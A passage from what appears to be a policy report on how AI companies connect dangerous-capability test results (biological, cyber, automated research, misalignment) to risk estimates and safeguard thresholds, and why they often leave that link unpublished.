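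The companies' conclusions are similarly vague. In the o3 report, OpenAI wrote that its biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. One of the four reported tests was near saturation, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI did not explain which result kept the model below the risk threshold, or what result would have put it above. The conclusion may have been right, since the Active Site trial later found that o3 and other models did not help novices much in the laboratory. But OpenAI could not have known that at the time, and readers could not tell how the scores led to the conclusion.

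In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined a broader sample of 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and early 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers such as METR and the UK's AI institute. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine items, and the average was 0.86. The reports did fairly well at disclosing what the testers evaluated (1.25) and how (1.15), but very badly at disclosing what access the testers had to the model (0.35) and whether anything might have compromised their independence (0.15).

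The item closest to a mapping is "assumptions", which includes how a test relates to real-world outcomes and which threat the testers had in mind. Twelve of the 20 reports addressed assumptions minimally, and the other eight did not address them at all. The scores measure what the reports disclose, not how well the testers worked, so a team that explained why nobody had reviewed its work would get full marks for review.

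The Future of Life Institute also compared which tests eight companies had reported for their 2025 models, and against which level of their own frameworks. The comparison covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4, Grok 4, and models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The totals below are counts of its entries.

| Risk | Companies that described their tests | Companies that set the results against a named level |
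|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical attacks | 4 of 8 | 3 |
| Cyberattacks | 5 of 8 | 1 |
| Automated AI research | 3 of 8 | 2 |
| Scheming and misalignment | 4 of 8 | 1 |

Comparing a result with a named level is the coarsest possible mapping and gives no estimate of probability or harm. Fewer than half of the reported sets of tests included even this comparison. Anthropic, for example, ran 23 private hacking challenges and simulated attacks on networks of 25 to 50 machines, but its policy had no formal cyber threshold. xAI's framework had the most explicit steps of any company's, but xAI reported tests of biological knowledge without relating them to any level and had no published rule connecting its test scores to those steps.

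The leading companies probably do better today. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and Anthropic and OpenAI now publish far longer ones. But more detail about a test does not by itself link the results to a risk model.

### Choosing tests by bottleneck

In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework for choosing cyber evaluations. They start from the chain of stages in an attack and look for the bottlenecks, the stages that hold attackers back most. They then choose tests that measure whether an AI model removes those bottlenecks.

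The multiplication in SaferAI's ransomware model explains why this makes sense. If every step has to succeed, an AI model that makes one step certain multiplies the attack's overall chance of success by 1 divided by that step's starting probability. In the ransomware baseline:

- running malicious code (50%): the overall chance could double
- getting in (60%): it could rise by a factor of 1.67
- moving between machines (65%): it could rise by a factor of 1.54
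- gathering the data (90%): it could rise by a factor of 1.11

A perfect score on a data-gathering test can therefore raise the estimate by at most 11%. A developer with time for one new test would learn much more from a test of running malicious code.

A step in an attack can be a bottleneck because it often fails or because it takes a lot of time or money. Suppose that attackers nearly always succeed at researching their targets but spend 60% of their time on it. If AI did that work instantly, they could make 2.5 times as many attempts in the same hours. Each attempt would be as likely to succeed as before, so there would be 2.5 times as many successful attacks. A good bottleneck analysis has to consider both kinds of bottleneck, which is one reason to start from real attacks rather than from a list of models' skills.

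For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind used eight challenges from this work to measure reconnaissance, tool development, tool use and operational security (avoiding detection). The Future of Life Institute records that the model crossed the company's alert threshold for cyber uplift, an early warning set below the level that matters, but did not reach that level. Google DeepMind applied the same idea to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, concluding that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently or completely help people through the "key bottleneck stages".

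This link is partial, but better than a general hacking score, because the steps come from an analysis of attacks and the company chose the indicators to match them. The alert threshold is a crude update rule, since crossing it warns the company that the next level is near. The mapping is the weak part. The eight challenges cover four skills, an average of two per skill, and a model that solves one of the two could be anywhere from barely competent to nearly expert. The material published with the result doesn't include an estimate of how many percentage points a solved challenge adds to an attacker's chance of success at that stage. SaferAI's method could supply such estimates. Google DeepMind's challenges already correspond to skills that attackers need, so experts would not have to guess how a cryptography puzzle relates to extortion.

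### Five published assessments

The next table compares five assessments with the four parts, using one risk from each assessment. The first two are from 2025. The other three are from August and September 2026, after the evidence cutoff for the latest AI Safety Index.

| Assessment | Step | Indicator | Mapping | Update rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, biological weapons | Five stages, from idea to release | Questions on all five stages, with virology tests | To a level, "High" | The level requires safeguards |
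| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyberattacks | Skills at bottlenecks | Eight challenges | To an alert threshold | An alert warns that a level is near |
| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, automated research | Research speeds up | The company's own measures of speed | From the measures to a speed-up factor | Safeguards at a factor of two |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyberattacks | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws without help | The level's definition names an ability, not a test | To a level, "Critical" | The level requires stronger safeguards |
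| Claude Opus 5.5, misalignment | Eight claims in the August risk report | Alignment tests, including impossible tasks | To a word, "low" | Rating carried over from August |

Every row has a recognisable step, and most also have an indicator, though the relation between the two varies. GPT-5's long-form questions follow the stages of a biological attack, so a reader could in principle see at which stage the model had improved. For Astra, the level is defined by what the model can do against well-protected systems, and OpenAI's announcement makes a claim about that ability as a whole.

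All but one of the mappings in the table end in a level or a word. In its assessment of automated research, Anthropic converts its evidence into a number, the factor by which AI has sped up the company's progress, and compares it with a threshold in the same unit. This mapping comes closest to an explicit link, but it omits the later part of the pathway because Anthropic does not estimate the chance that safeguards will fall behind at a given speed-up. The public also cannot recalculate the factor, because it depends on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

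Most of the update rules are the if-then rules from the frameworks, so they set safeguards without changing any estimate of risk. After Astra's move to "Critical", for example, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company thinks the expected damage from cyberattacks has risen by 10% or tenfold. The Opus 5.5 rating of "low" has no figure or condition attached, so a new model's test results could change the estimated risk a lot without changing the rating.

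### Why companies leave the link out

Some of the missing information is dangerous to publish. A sample question from a weapons benchmark might help someone with bad intentions, and it could also contaminate the test, because later models might train on it and get inflated scores. Elicitation details could help attackers get more out of a model, or help competitors. To address these concerns, Reed and colleagues suggest that a company could publish one example with the sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI did in 2024, or show the full details to an outside expert who then confirms publicly that the testing was sound.

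Secrecy cannot be the main explanation, however. It may account for the missing example questions, but xAI published the five stages of an attack, which are also sensitive, and the leading developers name the tests they run. Companies mostly leave out the mapping and the update rule, which would be much safer to publish. A sentence such as "a pass on this test would raise our estimate of successful attacks by half" would not help an attacker. Automated research is the exception, because a measure of how fast a company is moving is a commercial secret, as Anthropic argued in defending its redactions.

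Immature methods are a better explanation, and some companies offer it themselves. Cohere left radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks out of its framework because it considered the studies of their likelihood "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Google DeepMind attached no acceptance criteria to its misalignment levels because the levels are "exploratory". Meta wrote that it hoped sharing its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks. Outside experts largely agree that the methods are immature. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify in advance how a system might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI model used in open-ended settings.

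This justifies leaving out precise probabilities, but not the mapping itself. People who distrust point estimates have other methods, including one that Wisakanto and colleagues adapted from engineering and Jackson and colleagues describe. It guides assessors through the hazards and produces bands of risk, with every assumption written down. A company could use such bands for single steps. In the fraud chain, it might write that a pass on the deception test moves the conversation step from "rarely succeeds" to "often succeeds", and that it will then recheck whether its limits on new accounts are enough. That is imprecise, but an outsider could check whether the company followed through.

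The companies might answer that they weigh all the evidence together and that no single test is decisive. Reed and colleagues accept that this can be reasonable while the science is young. They ask for an indicative set of results, published in advance, that would signal a substantially higher risk than expected. This would be weaker than a binding rule, and a company that later changed its mind could say so and explain why. OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" for its own use, so it has done part of the work.

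Cost is an obstacle for small organisations. SaferAI had the resources for human experts in only one of its nine cyber scenarios, and covering all nine would have required about 450 sets of estimates per expert in each round. Developers also release models faster than anyone can convene experts. But a mapping from scores to probabilities needs redoing only when the test saturates or the assumptions change, and the $1.9 million cost of the Active Site trial is not much for a company that trains leading AI models. Developers could start more cheaply by mapping only the steps where the bottleneck arithmetic shows that a result could matter.

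Liability is the hardest reason to document, since companies have little to gain from citing it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal action, but reply that this exposure is part of accountability. Under California's SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. A company that had promised to stay under 7 successful frauds per 100 attempts would clearly break its promise by releasing a model with an estimate of 7.9, while one that had promised not to release a model "materially" better at deception could argue that it had kept its promise.

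A fine of that size would matter little to a large developer. A stated number could do more damage in a private lawsuit, particularly as the Future of Life Institute reports that wrongful-death claims against AI companies have multiplied. If a company estimated a 2% chance of a serious harm, judged it acceptable and released the model, its estimate would be strong evidence for the plaintiffs. Calling the risk "low" is safer for the company, even if 2% is what the company means.

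The incentives therefore discourage companies from being specific. A company that states a numerical threshold gains a few points in safety ratings, but under the law it also has more ways to break its commitments. Regulators could reduce this imbalance by protecting companies whose honest estimates later prove wrong, but not those that make no estimate, much as aviation authorities in many countries protect people who report their own mistakes. The protection would have to exclude estimates that a company had skewed to justify a release. To identify those, someone outside the company would need to see how it got from the test results to the number.
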